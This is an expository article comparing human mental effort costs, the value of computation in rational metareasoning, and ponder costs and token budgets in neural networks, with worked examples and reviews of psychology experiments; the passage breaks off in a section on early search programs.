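# Human effort costs, the value of computation and ponder costs in AI

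## How does a cost on thinking differ from a limit on thinking?

Effort costs, the value of computation and ponder costs are terms from neuroscience, the theory of rational decision and machine learning, respectively. They describe how much thinking a person or a machine does before acting. All three fields start from the observation that more thinking usually improves a decision, but by less and less, and that at some point the thinking stops. It may stop because further thinking would improve the decision too little to justify its cost, or because the thinker has reached a limit. These explanations are easy to confuse, and much of the comparison between brains and AI systems depends on distinguishing them.

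Psychologists and neuroscientists study mental effort with tasks that usually demand cognitive control, the capacity to override habitual responses in favour of a current goal. One example is naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, when the habit is to read the word. People tend to avoid such tasks, and the amount of reward a person will give up to avoid one is its effort cost. Researchers disagree about what this cost reflects. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* lists proposals that include lost mental leisure and opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time or processing capacity. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, found no consensus even on what effort is or how to measure it.

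Computer scientists faced this problem when they designed programs that had to act before they could compute everything relevant. Metareasoning means deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Russell and Wefald set out the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its main quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a computation is expected to improve a decision minus the cost of that computation.

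The machine-learning work concerns neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a training loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. Most networks spend the same amount of computation on an easy input as on a hard one. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) let a network repeat its computation a variable number of times and added a ponder cost to the loss, which grows with the number of steps. The network learns a halting policy, a rule that determines at each step whether to stop.

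### Two problems with the same answer

Let U(n) be the expected benefit of acting after n steps of thought, λ the price of a step, and B the largest number of steps available. An agent that pays for its thinking has to

maximise U(n) − λn,

while an agent that thinks for free under a limit has to

maximise U(n) subject to n ≤ B.

Setting a cost per step of thinking determines how many steps are taken. A limit instead sets the number of steps directly, at least while thinking still helps, and that number implies a cost per step.

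A limit on thinking implies a cost per step, which is the limit's Lagrange multiplier. If the agent has used all B steps and would still gain from another, the limit binds, and the multiplier is the slope of U at B, which measures the gain per step from raising the limit slightly. An agent with no limit but with that cost per step would also stop at B, provided each step helps less than the one before. If the limit is high enough that the agent has no use for more steps, the multiplier is zero. *CLAUSE* (2025) gives a version of this for a question-answering system with separate budgets for tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), delay and the size of the graph it searches. At the optimum, each budget's multiplier equals the accuracy gained by relaxing that budget by one unit.

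A small example makes the problem concrete. An agent's chance of solving a problem after n steps is 1 − 0.5^n, which is 50% after one step, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. A solution earns 10 and a step costs 1. The first step adds 5 to the expected reward, the next adds 2.5 and the third 1.25. A fourth would add only 0.625, less than it costs, so the agent stops after three. An agent with free steps and a limit of three also stops after three, and nobody who sees only that stopping point can tell which agent they are watching. Changing the reward separates them:

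| Reward | Steps at a price of 1 | Steps under a limit of 3 | Price implied by the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.31 to 0.63 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.63 to 1.25 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.5 |

The implied price is a range because steps can't be divided. Any price between the gain from the third step and the gain from the fourth, for example, results in three steps. When the stakes rise, the implied price rises just enough to keep the number of steps the same, whereas a real price stays fixed and the number of steps changes.

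Economists have used both a limit and a cost. In the theory of rational inattention, attention is scarce and people choose which information to process. Sims's 2003 model strictly limited how much they could process, whereas most later work puts a cost on each unit of information. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) show that the two are dual to each other in a static problem, where the cost per unit, λ, is the limit's "endogenous shadow cost". They prefer a cost, partly because it seems more realistic that people choose how much to attend in total. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) instead uses a limit, which it treats as a second budget alongside the consumer's wealth, with its own price. The theory applies unchanged to a machine.

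Engineers can exploit the equivalence and enforce a limit by searching for its price. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, did this for reasoning models, language models that learn in training to write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Their method is reinforcement learning, which needs two more terms. A reward is a score for an outcome, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation; for a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. Liu and colleagues maximise expected reward subject to an average response length of at most B tokens. After each batch of answers they update the multiplier,

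λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1),

where L̄ is the batch's average length and η a small step size, and they keep λ between zero and a ceiling. Answers that run over budget push up what they call the "effective price of tokens". Once the model stays within budget the price drifts to zero and training goes on as if there were no budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each of several budgets, which rises whenever the share of runs that overspend exceeds a target. A formula with a price in it can therefore be a limit in disguise. What the designers chose in these systems was the budget, and λ is whatever it takes to meet it.

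### Four tests

One test, already in the table, is to change the reward and see whether the amount of computation changes. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a formal condition. If a fixed limit is the only constraint, people can give a task the same attention at a low reward as at a high one, at no extra cost. Their low-reward choices should therefore never be worse than the ones they would have made with their high-reward attention. The condition fails for several perceptual tasks. In one experiment from *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), participants judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. A correct answer raised their chance of winning a fixed sum by between 5 and 95 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Participants could have attended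 better at the lowest reward but did not, so they behaved as though attention had a cost.

If a higher reward doesn't change how much people think, that is weaker evidence for a limit than it seems. In the example above, any reward between 8 and 16 leads to three steps, so raising it from 10 to 15 would change nothing. Caplin and colleagues found no strong evidence against a fixed limit when people judged the size of an angle. They suggest that people may reach their perceptual limit even for small prizes, or that they could do better but the usual prizes don't make it worthwhile. The experimenter also has to measure the right quantity. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, higher rewards made people faster and no less accurate, while higher penalties made them slower and more accurate. An experimenter who used response time to measure thinking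 would have concluded that people think less when the reward is higher.

Visual working memory, which briefly stores what a person has just seen, is a harder case. In *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, Van den Berg and Ma (2018) proposed that the brain minimises memory error plus λ times a neural cost. They compared this model with one that has a fixed total resource, using data from 47 people who knew that some items were more likely to come up than others. The cost model fitted 27 people better and the fixed-total model fitted 20 better, with a negligible average difference. This would be expected from the duality, since both models give more resource to the likelier items. A separate estimate of the total resource favoured the cost model.

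Van den Berg, Zou and colleagues (2023) later tested the cost model directly in *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task*, which describes three online experiments with bonuses of up to about $10. Memory was no more precise when more money was at stake, although simulations of the model had predicted that it would be. They acknowledge that money may be a poor incentive for this kind of resource. A meta-analysis, *Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory*, reports that reward does help, but some studies of this question attach different rewards to different items within a trial. A person with a fixed total could show a reward effect in such a study by shifting memory from low-reward items to high-reward ones. A fixed total currently seems the more likely explanation for memory of simple, briefly shown patterns.

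Another test is whether computation stops below the maximum. Graves gave his networks both a ponder cost and a hard limit of 100 steps, and they used far fewer in every experiment, so something other than the limit was stopping them. He notes that a network with no constraint tends to ponder for as long as it can. Stopping early does not always indicate a cost, because an agent may also stop when it has nothing more to gain. In the halving example there is always more to gain, so an agent that stops at two steps when three are available must be responding to a cost.

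The third test changes the value of the alternatives. Suppose each step takes a minute, and the agent's price of 1 is simply what other work would pay for that minute. If the other work starts to pay 2, the agent should stop after two steps, since the third adds only 1.25. An agent with a limit of three on this problem would carry on to three. (One popular account takes the feeling of effort itself to be a signal of opportunity cost, though *When do we experience effort?* disputes this.)

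A limit shared between tasks also makes effort on one task sensitive to the alternatives. If an agent has six free steps to divide between two problems worth 10 each, it spends three on each. If one reward rises to 40, it moves one step to that problem, leaving two for the other. An agent with no limit but a cost of 1 per step would take five steps on the more valuable problem and still take three on the other. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same contrast in finance. When investors' information is subject to a fixed limit, trouble in one market draws attention away from a healthy one and so spreads to it. With a constant cost per unit of information, the two markets would stay independent. The test therefore works only if the experimenter knows which tasks share the budget.

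The cost of effort may also change with experience. *Worth the work?* examined how monkeys traded physical effort against reward. A model in which each animal used previous trials to learn how much effort to expect, correcting its expectation after every error, fitted better than one with a fixed cost. *The pleasure of effort* describes evidence that people come to value effort and seek it out when reward has repeatedly followed it, so the cost may even become a benefit. Limits can shift with practice too, so evidence of a changed cost has to show a change in what the agent will give up to avoid a step, not just in how many steps it can manage.

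### Where a price can sit

Even when the tests point to a cost on thinking, they don't show where it is applied. It may exist only in the designer's training loss. Graves minimised the prediction error plus τ times the ponder cost. He chose τ by hand, and the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to it. This penalty applies only during training. Afterwards the network runs its halting policy without using τ, so changing the penalty means training again. The multiplier in *LACONIC* also applies only during training. One of the models that Liu and colleagues trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens later averaged 1,556 tokens on one mathematics benchmark and 3,976 on a harder one. Neither the budget nor the multiplier was operating by then. Apart from a hard limit of 32,000 tokens, the lengths came from what the model had learned in training.

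A system can also include the cost of thinking in an explicit calculation at run time. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), every computation has a stated cost, and the agent stops when no further computation has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts the same rule for language models. Changing the cost between two problems changes the next stopping point without retraining. Such a system passes the reward test easily. It responds to alternatives only if the stated cost includes them, and if the cost is a constant set by a programmer, experience will never alter it.

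The remaining possibility is a learned cost signal. The system estimates from experience what further computation costs and weighs this against the benefits while it runs. The case for a learned signal is clearest when the cost is the value of time, because a constant can't follow changes in that value. *Performance-gated deliberation* stresses that the value of time depends on what else the agent could be doing, which changes with the context, so the agent has to keep track of it. Animals, for example, learn to value the same food differently when food is plentiful and when it is scarce.

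A system can also learn when to stop without representing any cost. If the agent from the example is trained at a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 per step, it only needs to retain "stop after three". If it is shown the reward and trained at 5, 10 and 20, it can learn a table with the entries two, three and four, and would then pass the reward test without any estimate of the cost. Suppose the cost then rises to 2 per step, but the system encounters the change only on problems worth 10. A system that estimates the cost revises that one number, and its stopping points fall to one, two and three steps across the three rewards. A system with only the table corrects the middle entry to two, but still takes two steps for a reward of 5 and four for a reward of 20 until it relearns those entries.

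## Why does mental effort cost people anything?

Psychologists have good evidence that people will pay to avoid mental effort, but much less evidence about what they save by avoiding it. Most of the competing explanations predict the same results on the same few tasks, so it helps to know what those tasks measure.

### Measuring the cost

In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the one N places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, the second K is a match in the 2-back but not in the 1-back. When N is raised, the person has to hold more letters in mind and keep track of their order, while the pace and length of the task can stay the same.

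In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) had 25 younger adults (aged 18 to 30) and 25 older adults (63 to 88) practice several levels of a task and rate the effort of each from 0 to 21. The researchers measured accuracy as d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell matches from non-matches.

| Level | Accuracy, younger | Effort, younger | Accuracy, older | Effort, older |
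| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-back | 3.42 | 6.7 | 3.13 | 9.0 |
| 2-back | 2.84 | 11.1 | 2.11 | 13.3 |
| 3-back | 2.26 | 14.3 | 1.74 | 14.3 |
| 4-back | 1.65 | 15.5 | 1.39 | 14.8 |
| 5-back | 1.53 | 15.7 | – | – |
| 6-back | 1.08 | 15.6 | – | – |

Ratings can't be converted into money, so Westbrook and colleagues also measured effort discounting, the amount by which a task's demands lower the value of the pay for doing it. Participants chose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2. If they picked the harder level, the next offer for the 1-back went up, and otherwise it went down. Each adjustment was half the size of the last, so after six choices the offer was within a couple of cents of the amount that made the two options equally attractive. For younger adults, $2 for the 4-back was worth about the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, so their effort cost was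 $1.02. The effort cost for older adults was $1.60.

Every level took the same time, and pay depended on keeping up the effort rather than on accuracy. The cost still rose with N after the researchers allowed for each person's accuracy and speed, so a dislike of failing can't be the whole explanation. The method measures only how much more the 4-back costs than the 1-back, so it leaves out the cost of the 1-back itself.

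In a demand-selection task, people choose repeatedly between an easier and a harder option, with no prices attached. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had 43 people choose between two decks of cards 500 times each. Each card showed a coloured number, and the colour determined whether participants had to judge the number's size or whether it was even. The colour, and so the task, changed from the previous trial 10% of the time in the easier deck and 90% of the time in the harder one. Nobody told the participants about this difference, yet they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 84% of them chose it more often than the harder one.

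The experiment was designed to rule out obvious alternative explanations. Participants believed that the session would last an hour whichever deck they chose, so they had no reason to expect the easier deck to get them out sooner. Fourteen people made more errors on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said afterwards that they had never noticed a difference, and they chose it 71% of the time. Avoidance can be stronger with other tasks. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, people chose the easier option on 87% of trials. But in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, where experiments used two fairly similar levels of demand, participants were largely indifferent and some preferred the harder one.

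People sometimes accept pain to avoid mental effort. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020) asked 39 volunteers to choose between 20 seconds of an N-back and 20 seconds of heat on the forearm. They adjusted the temperature for each person, up to a level that the person would rate at 80 on a scale where 100 meant "extremely intense". Participants accepted that level about 28% of the time to avoid the 4-back. Although they usually chose the 4-back, a purely nominal effort cost could hardly explain how often they chose the heat. People chose the N-back faster when the heat was more intense, but a harder N-back didn't make them choose the heat faster.

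### Does effort feel bad?

People could avoid effort without disliking it, just as they might take a shorter route home without disliking the longer one. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) looked directly at feelings by combining 170 studies, which covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with separate items for mental demand and frustration. Tasks rated as more mentally demanding were also rated as more frustrating, with a standardised slope of 0.85. Of the 15 task and participant characteristics they tested, only region changed this association, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia. They concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive.

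The association is strong, but the questionnaire does not fully support the conclusion. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the mental-demand item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely a person thinks. They also doubt that the sample included much thinking that people had started for their own reasons, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite association. Other studies support both points. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, people felt negative about effort that a task required and positive about effort that they chose to give. *Mental effort and discomfort* tracked ratings of both during a memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated at 0.46, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. Effort ratings tended to fall during the task while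 discomfort rose, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat it.

Effort and unpleasantness usually go together in tasks that somebody else has set. It is less clear whether a person has a single effort cost that applies across tasks. David and colleagues note that people's results on the various choice tasks correlate only weakly with one another.

### Something that runs out

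Explanations of the cost differ in what they take effort to be. Effort could come from a shortage, in which case the brain uses something up and thinking gets worse whether or not the person wants to continue. It could instead be the brain's estimate of what thinking costs, which might change even if every reserve in the brain stayed the same. A third possibility is that the estimate tracks a shortage, so that the brain cuts back before anything runs out. In the terms of the previous section, the shortage is a limit, and an estimate that tracks it would be the brain's calculation of the price that the limit implies.

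Ego depletion, the best-known shortage theory, holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used self-control should do worse at the next task that needs it. A typical experiment gives one group a demanding task and another group an easy one, then compares them on a second task. In 2010 a meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues put the average difference between the groups at about six tenths of a standard deviation (d = 0.62). Large replications have since found average effects close to zero. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported an effect of 0.04 from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues reported an effect of 0.06 from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people.

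The first tasks in those experiments lasted minutes, so the results don't show that a full day of hard thinking leaves people unaffected. But they do make it hard to believe that a quickly emptied store explains why people give up half their pay to avoid the 4-back. Some researchers thought that the store was blood glucose, but *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* points out that demanding tasks change blood sugar far too little to produce the impairments seen in people whose blood sugar is really low. A simple shortage also doesn't explain why higher rewards often get more effort out of people.

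André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019), in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, keep the idea of a declining resource, but the resource is the strength of connections in a brain network rather than a fuel. In their model, this network generates the signal for effort, and intensive use weakens its connections. The network then has to recruit more of its units to produce the same signal, which the person feels as fatigue. People weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to continue, and the weakened connections count as one of the costs, so the estimated cost of effort tracks a shortage. The paper also mentions a difference between mental and muscular fatigue that any shortage theory has to explain. A muscle can tire until it can't contract at all, but nobody has shown that mental fatigue reaches such a point.

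### What else the mind could be doing

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed that the feeling of effort is the conscious experience of an opportunity cost. Some mental processes can serve only a limited number of purposes at once, so using them for one task means forgoing other uses. This explanation doesn't require a mental resource to run out. A maths problem should feel harder with a smartphone within reach, because the phone offers a better alternative. It should feel no harder in the evening than in the morning if the alternatives and the value of solving it are the same.

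On this view, effort is the brain's estimate of the value of what else it could be doing. Alternatives matter because capacity is limited, but that capacity stays the same and only the estimate changes. Some evidence fits this view. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, a 2025 review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, cites studies in which opportunity costs partly explain people's fatigue, boredom and changes in how much effort they put in. Mental fatigue that builds up over hours and goes away with rest is harder to explain this way, unless the value of the alternatives happens to change on the same schedule.

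The theory also assumes that the capacity is limited. This needs explaining, because the brain can keep a person upright while processing a whole visual scene without any feeling of effort, yet it can't run several kinds of deliberate thought in parallel. One explanation, which Otto and colleagues take from work by Musslick and Cohen, is that tasks share representations. Someone who has learned to recognise red can use that knowledge both to sort laundry and to check whether fruit is ripe. Sharing representations helps people learn quickly and generalise well, but it also creates the limit, because two tasks that use the same representation at the same time interfere with each other, and even a small overlap can ruin both. Cognitive control prevents this by allowing only one task at a time.

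On this account too, the cost of a task is the value of the alternatives that it keeps out, so effort is an estimate that tracks a shortage. The shortage consists of having to take turns. It exists from the first second of a task and doesn't get worse with use. (How the brain might set the amount of control, given such a cost, is a separate problem.)

Two predictions of the bottleneck account have held up. The first is that keeping a representation in place should be effortful, because it blocks the others for longer. People do prefer memory tasks with frequent updating to ones that require holding the same contents. The second is that tasks should take more effort when they overlap, and people do avoid switching between tasks that use the same stimuli and responses. *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?* (Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool, 2026) extends this finding to switches between states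 of control. Another experiment in the review asked how much pay people wanted for slightly different versions of the N-back, and the need to resist distractors was among the features that raised their price most.

### Information and energy

The next account starts from habits. Suppose that a person has a default policy, q, which gives the probability of each response when they make no effort, and that the current goal calls for a different policy, p. The KL divergence measures how far p departs from q:

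D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible responses a and the result is in bits. Take the word "red" printed in green. If habit makes someone read the word 90% of the time and name the ink 10% of the time, then naming the ink 90% of the time is a departure of about 2.5 bits. If habit had been evenly split, the same behaviour would be a departure of only 0.5 bits, and if habit had already favoured the ink by nine to one it would be zero. Effort should therefore fall as practice changes the habit, even though the person ends up doing exactly the same thing.

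In a 2019 version, Zénon and colleagues measure the divergence between what a person believes before and after seeing the stimulus, and treat the effort cost as proportional to it. Otto and colleagues explain that this proportionality rests on ideas about energy-efficient neural codes, according to which changing beliefs takes energy and bigger changes take more. The divergence then stands in for energy use, and effort is an estimate that tracks a shortage only if energy is scarce and the brain keeps track of it. Otto and colleagues add that two belief changes with the same divergence might take different amounts of energy, depending on how neurons implement them.

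The brain accounts for about 2% of the body's mass and 20% of its energy use. Roughly four fifths of that energy goes on upkeep, so the part that varies with what a person is thinking about is about 4% of the body's energy use. That is not negligible, but it is small enough that theories of mental effort based on energy need to explain why some thoughts take so much more effort than others.

One explanation comes from network control theory, which engineers developed to work out how inputs can steer a connected system into a chosen state. The theory measures the energy of steering as the sum of the squared inputs. If a pattern of brain activity would lose 10% of its strength at every moment without support, an input of 0.1 keeps it going, at an energy of 0.01. A less stable pattern that would lose half its strength needs an input of 0.5, at an energy of 0.25, or 25 times as much. On this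 account, controlled thought takes effort because it requires states that the brain's wiring makes hard to reach or hold. Brain scans that trace the wiring partly fit this explanation. The regions best placed to push the brain into hard-to-reach states are the frontal, parietal and cingulate ones that researchers associate with cognitive control.

The energy in this theory is a property of a mathematical model, and treating it as fuel requires a further assumption. The brain would also have to monitor its own energy use, and Otto and colleagues observe that the theory tacitly assumes it does so perfectly. Under that assumption, effort is an estimate of energy use, and it tracks a shortage to the extent that energy is limited.

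*Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* proposes a more specific limit, the supply of glycogen, which is a form of glucose stored in the cells that support neurons. Glycogen normally supplies only a few per cent of the brain's energy, but it can sustain activity when demand exceeds what the blood can supply. In experiments on the mouse optic nerve, it kept the nerve responding for up to 20 minutes without any glucose. In this model, the brain plans how to use its glycogen, like a marathon runner who holds back early on. An agent that wants only reward, but expects to need its reserves later, will appear to avoid effort now, so the brain may not dislike effort itself. This is the clearest case of an estimate that tracks a shortage, although nobody has measured glycogen in people's brains while they decide whether to think.

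The best-known evidence from people concerns a chemical building up in the brain rather than a fuel running out. In 2022 Wiehler and colleagues had one group do hard versions of control tasks for more than six hours while another group did easy ones, and measured brain chemistry with magnetic resonance spectroscopy. The hard group ended the day with more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in cognitive control. Their choices also shifted towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that control becomes harder to exert because the brain has to prevent glutamate from accumulating to harmful levels. On this account, the brain would run short of capacity to clear glutamate, and effort would be an estimate that tracks this shortage. The study can't establish that glutamate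 caused the change in choices, since other things presumably also changed over six hours of hard work.

The brain may sometimes limit its energy use even when energy isn't scarce. Otto and colleagues describe experiments in which scientists lifted a natural limit on energy production in the memory circuits of flies and mice, and the animals stored long-term memories better. Their brains could therefore have done more than they normally did. Evolution may have favored saving neural energy when food was scarce, and that tendency may have persisted.

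### Why is the 3-back harder than the 2-back?

An explanation of effort should explain why people find the 3-back more effortful than the 2-back. A simple shortage of some resource doesn't account for much, because participants in the choice experiments decide before the round begins. Their brains have to anticipate how effortful a level will be, whatever it later uses up.

The opportunity cost theory has a different problem, which is that its predictions depend on how opportunity cost is defined. Suppose that the best alternative to the N-back is to let one's mind wander. Mind-wandering is worth the same during the 2-back as during the 3-back, so if both tasks rule it out, the opportunity cost should be equal. Otto and colleagues also consider the possibility that the 2-back leaves more capacity free for mind-wandering than the 3-back does, in which case the cost would rise with N. They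 suggest that the concept "may be under-constrained". This is a serious objection, because a theory that can predict either result gets no support from whichever occurs.

The bottleneck account better explains the step from 1-back to 2-back. In the 1-back, people have to encode a letter, hold it and compare it with the next, while in the 2-back they also have to update positions and suppress the letter in between. Going from 2-back to 3-back adds more of the same operations but no new kind. Otto and colleagues suggest that interference could explain the extra effort cost, particularly interference from lures, which are letters that match a recent letter but not the one in the right position. In Westbrook and colleagues' experiment, however, the number of lures per run fell from six in the 2-back to five in the 3-back and three in the 4-back, while the effort cost kept rising. Each lure would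 have to interfere more as people hold more letters. This is plausible, but the account doesn't include an estimate of how much more.

The information account can also predict either that cost rises with N or that it doesn't. If the relevant beliefs are about the response, N makes little difference, because the response is always "match" or "no match". With one match in every four letters, certainty about the answer provides 0.81 bits on average at every level, and since people are less certain at higher levels, the divergence should if anything shrink. Otto and colleagues also count beliefs about the remembered sequence, which gets longer as N increases, so their cost rises. That choice is reasonable, but it is the same kind of choice that they criticise in the case of opportunity cost.

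The most direct answer comes from network control theory, in which holding three letters in order requires a less stable pattern of activity than holding two, and so needs more input. Nobody has yet measured those patterns and calculated the energy needed for each number of letters.

To show how such measurements could work, Otto and colleagues trained small neural networks on either the 1-back or the 2-back and compared their activity before and after each stimulus. The 2-back network had to keep track of a letter that was irrelevant now but would matter on the next trial. Its activity therefore moved further, its KL divergence was larger and it was harder to shield from distractors, so all three accounts predicted more effort for the 2-back. The simulations show that researchers can state the accounts precisely enough to test, but this comparison can't distinguish between them because all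 three make the same prediction. The extension to the 3-back is an expectation that the simulations didn't test.

A harder test for these accounts would be to predict how the cost grows with difficulty, not just that it grows. Younger adults' effort ratings rose by 4.4 points from the 1-back to the 2-back, by 3.2 to the 3-back and by 1.2 to the 4-back, so they were levelling off. The money that Westbrook and colleagues' participants gave up rose roughly in a straight line. Vogel and colleagues found that aversion grew with the square of N, so each extra letter added more than the last. The different scales probably explain part of the disagreement, but none of the accounts currently predicts any of these curves.

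### Does the feeling of effort signal a cost?

Several of these accounts treat the feeling of effort as a signal of some cost. *When do we experience effort?* presents two philosophical objections. The first is that this idea needs two incompatible notions of cost. Suppose reading a difficult book for a book club is worth 10 to you, and watching television instead is worth 5. The reading feels effortful. Then the book gets good, reading becomes worth 15, and the feeling of effort vanishes. Television is still worth 5, so the feeling must depend on how the alternative compares with what you are doing. Now suppose you are cycling up a steep hill to a party. You hear that better and better guests are coming, which raises the party's value from 10 to 1,000, but the hill still feels effortful. This feeling seems to depend on an absolute cost, which no benefit can cancel.

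The other objection is that many costs don't feel like effort. A child who keeps watching television instead of doing homework risks a teacher's anger. This cost may well influence what the child does, but watching television doesn't feel hard, whereas doing the homework does. A theory that equates effort with a signal of cost must still explain which costs produce the feeling, and according to the objection, that further account would be the real explanation of effort. The paper instead proposes that people feel effort when they resist a signal that pushes them to do something else, such as boredom, fatigue, hunger or pain.

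The first objection counts against any single formula for felt effort, including the version of opportunity cost in which only the comparison matters. It is weaker against a theory with several costs, since muscle fatigue and the appeal of television might each add to felt effort. Otto and colleagues describe another possibility, that people feel effort when they put a lot into a task and notice little progress. This would explain why an absorbing task can demand intense concentration yet feel effortless.

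The second objection is more serious because it applies to all the accounts above. But a cost theorist can accept that effort is resistance to boredom or fatigue and still ask why boredom and fatigue exist and what makes them stronger. The answer could be an opportunity cost or a limited store of energy. The objection also doesn't affect the choice experiments, because an effort cost of $1.02 measures what people give up, whatever they feel while doing the task.

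### Effort that people want

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals value effort as well as avoid it. Much of this evidence is about the results of effort. People will pay more for furniture they have assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made, and rats, pigeons, starlings and locusts seem to value food more when they have had to work for it. These findings are compatible with effort being costly. One explanation is that hard work leaves an animal in a worse state, so the food seems better by contrast. This explanation works only if the effort was unpleasant.

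Other cases are harder to reconcile with the idea that effort is simply a cost. Many species will work for food even when identical food is free. Some people seek out demanding mental activity, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Westbrook and colleagues found that people who scored higher on this trait gave up less money to avoid hard levels of the N-back, although it accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Boredom may partly explain these cases, since a harder task can be a relief from one that is too easy.

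Effort may also gain value through learning. According to the theory of learned industriousness, when effort regularly comes before reward, the sensation of effort comes to signal reward and takes on some of the reward's value. In a 1979 experiment that David and colleagues describe, Eisenberger and colleagues rewarded five rats for running back and forth along an alley five times and another five for doing it once. The rats that had worked harder then put more effort into pressing a lever, which they had never been trained to do. Groups of five are very small, but Inzlicht and colleagues cite similar results with students and children, who persisted longer at new tasks after being rewarded for demanding ones.

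Such persistence may mean that effort has become less unpleasant, or just that the person or rat expects it to be rewarded. Take the agent from the previous section, which stops after three steps when success is worth 10 and a step costs 1. If training halves the cost of a step, the agent will take four steps, because the fourth adds 0.625 and now costs only 0.5. It will also take four steps if the cost stays the same but training convinces it that success will be worth 20. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by telling people what each option pays, as in effort discounting, and checking whether those with a history of rewarded effort still give up less money to avoid the harder task.

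Learning might lower the cost of effort without making effort pleasant. The animal studies measured behaviour, not feelings, and David and colleagues found that more mentally demanding tasks were more frustrating even for people with a university education, who have presumably often been rewarded for thinking hard.

A constant effort cost, λ, describes people poorly. The cost of the same N-back level differs between younger and older adults, and people feel differently about effort they have chosen. If learned industriousness does change the cost, two people offered the same pay for the same task could stop at different points because their past effort was rewarded differently. A model with a fixed λ might describe one person in one session well, but it would need a new value for the next person and perhaps for the same person a year later.

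## When is a computation worth doing?

In Russell and Wefald's 1991 theory, a computation is a kind of action. It takes time but changes only what the agent believes, so it has no value in itself. It is worth the time only if it might lead the agent to do something better than it otherwise would have.

Suppose an agent has to choose between action A, which is worth 5, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. B is worth 4 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A and gets 5. If it first works out what B is worth, half the time it finds 8 and takes B, and half the time it finds 0 and takes A. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. The computation raises the expected payoff by 1.5, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

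The computation helps only when it changes the agent's choice. If A were worth 9, the agent would learn just as much about B but still take A, so the benefit would be zero. The benefit is greatest, at 2, when A is worth 4 and the agent has no reason to prefer either action before the computation.

In general, let α be the action that looks best now and α_S the action that will look best after a computation S. The value of computation, in the notation of Russell and Wefald's book as Liu (1999) summarises it, is

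V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|),

where U is the worth of an action and TC is the cost of the time that S takes. The agent carries out whichever computation has the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then acts.

The value of a computation can depend on options that it reveals nothing about. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with one option worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another worth 0.25 or 1.75, where finding out about either costs 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should investigate the first. Learning only about the second wouldn't change the agent's choice, because both of its possible values are higher than the first option's average of zero. If there is also a third option that is certainly worth 1, learning about the second has a benefit of 0.375, against 0.25 for the first, so the agent should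 start with the second. An agent therefore can't rank its computations once and reuse the ranking for every decision.

### Two early programs

The statistician I. J. Good had already suggested in 1968, before Russell and Wefald's work, that a chess program could control its search this way. Russell and Wefald applied their version of the idea to the board game Othello, where a program chooses a move by examining a tree of possible moves and replies. Here, computation means evaluating more positions in the tree. The program can skip many positions because no change in their evaluation could alter which move looks best.

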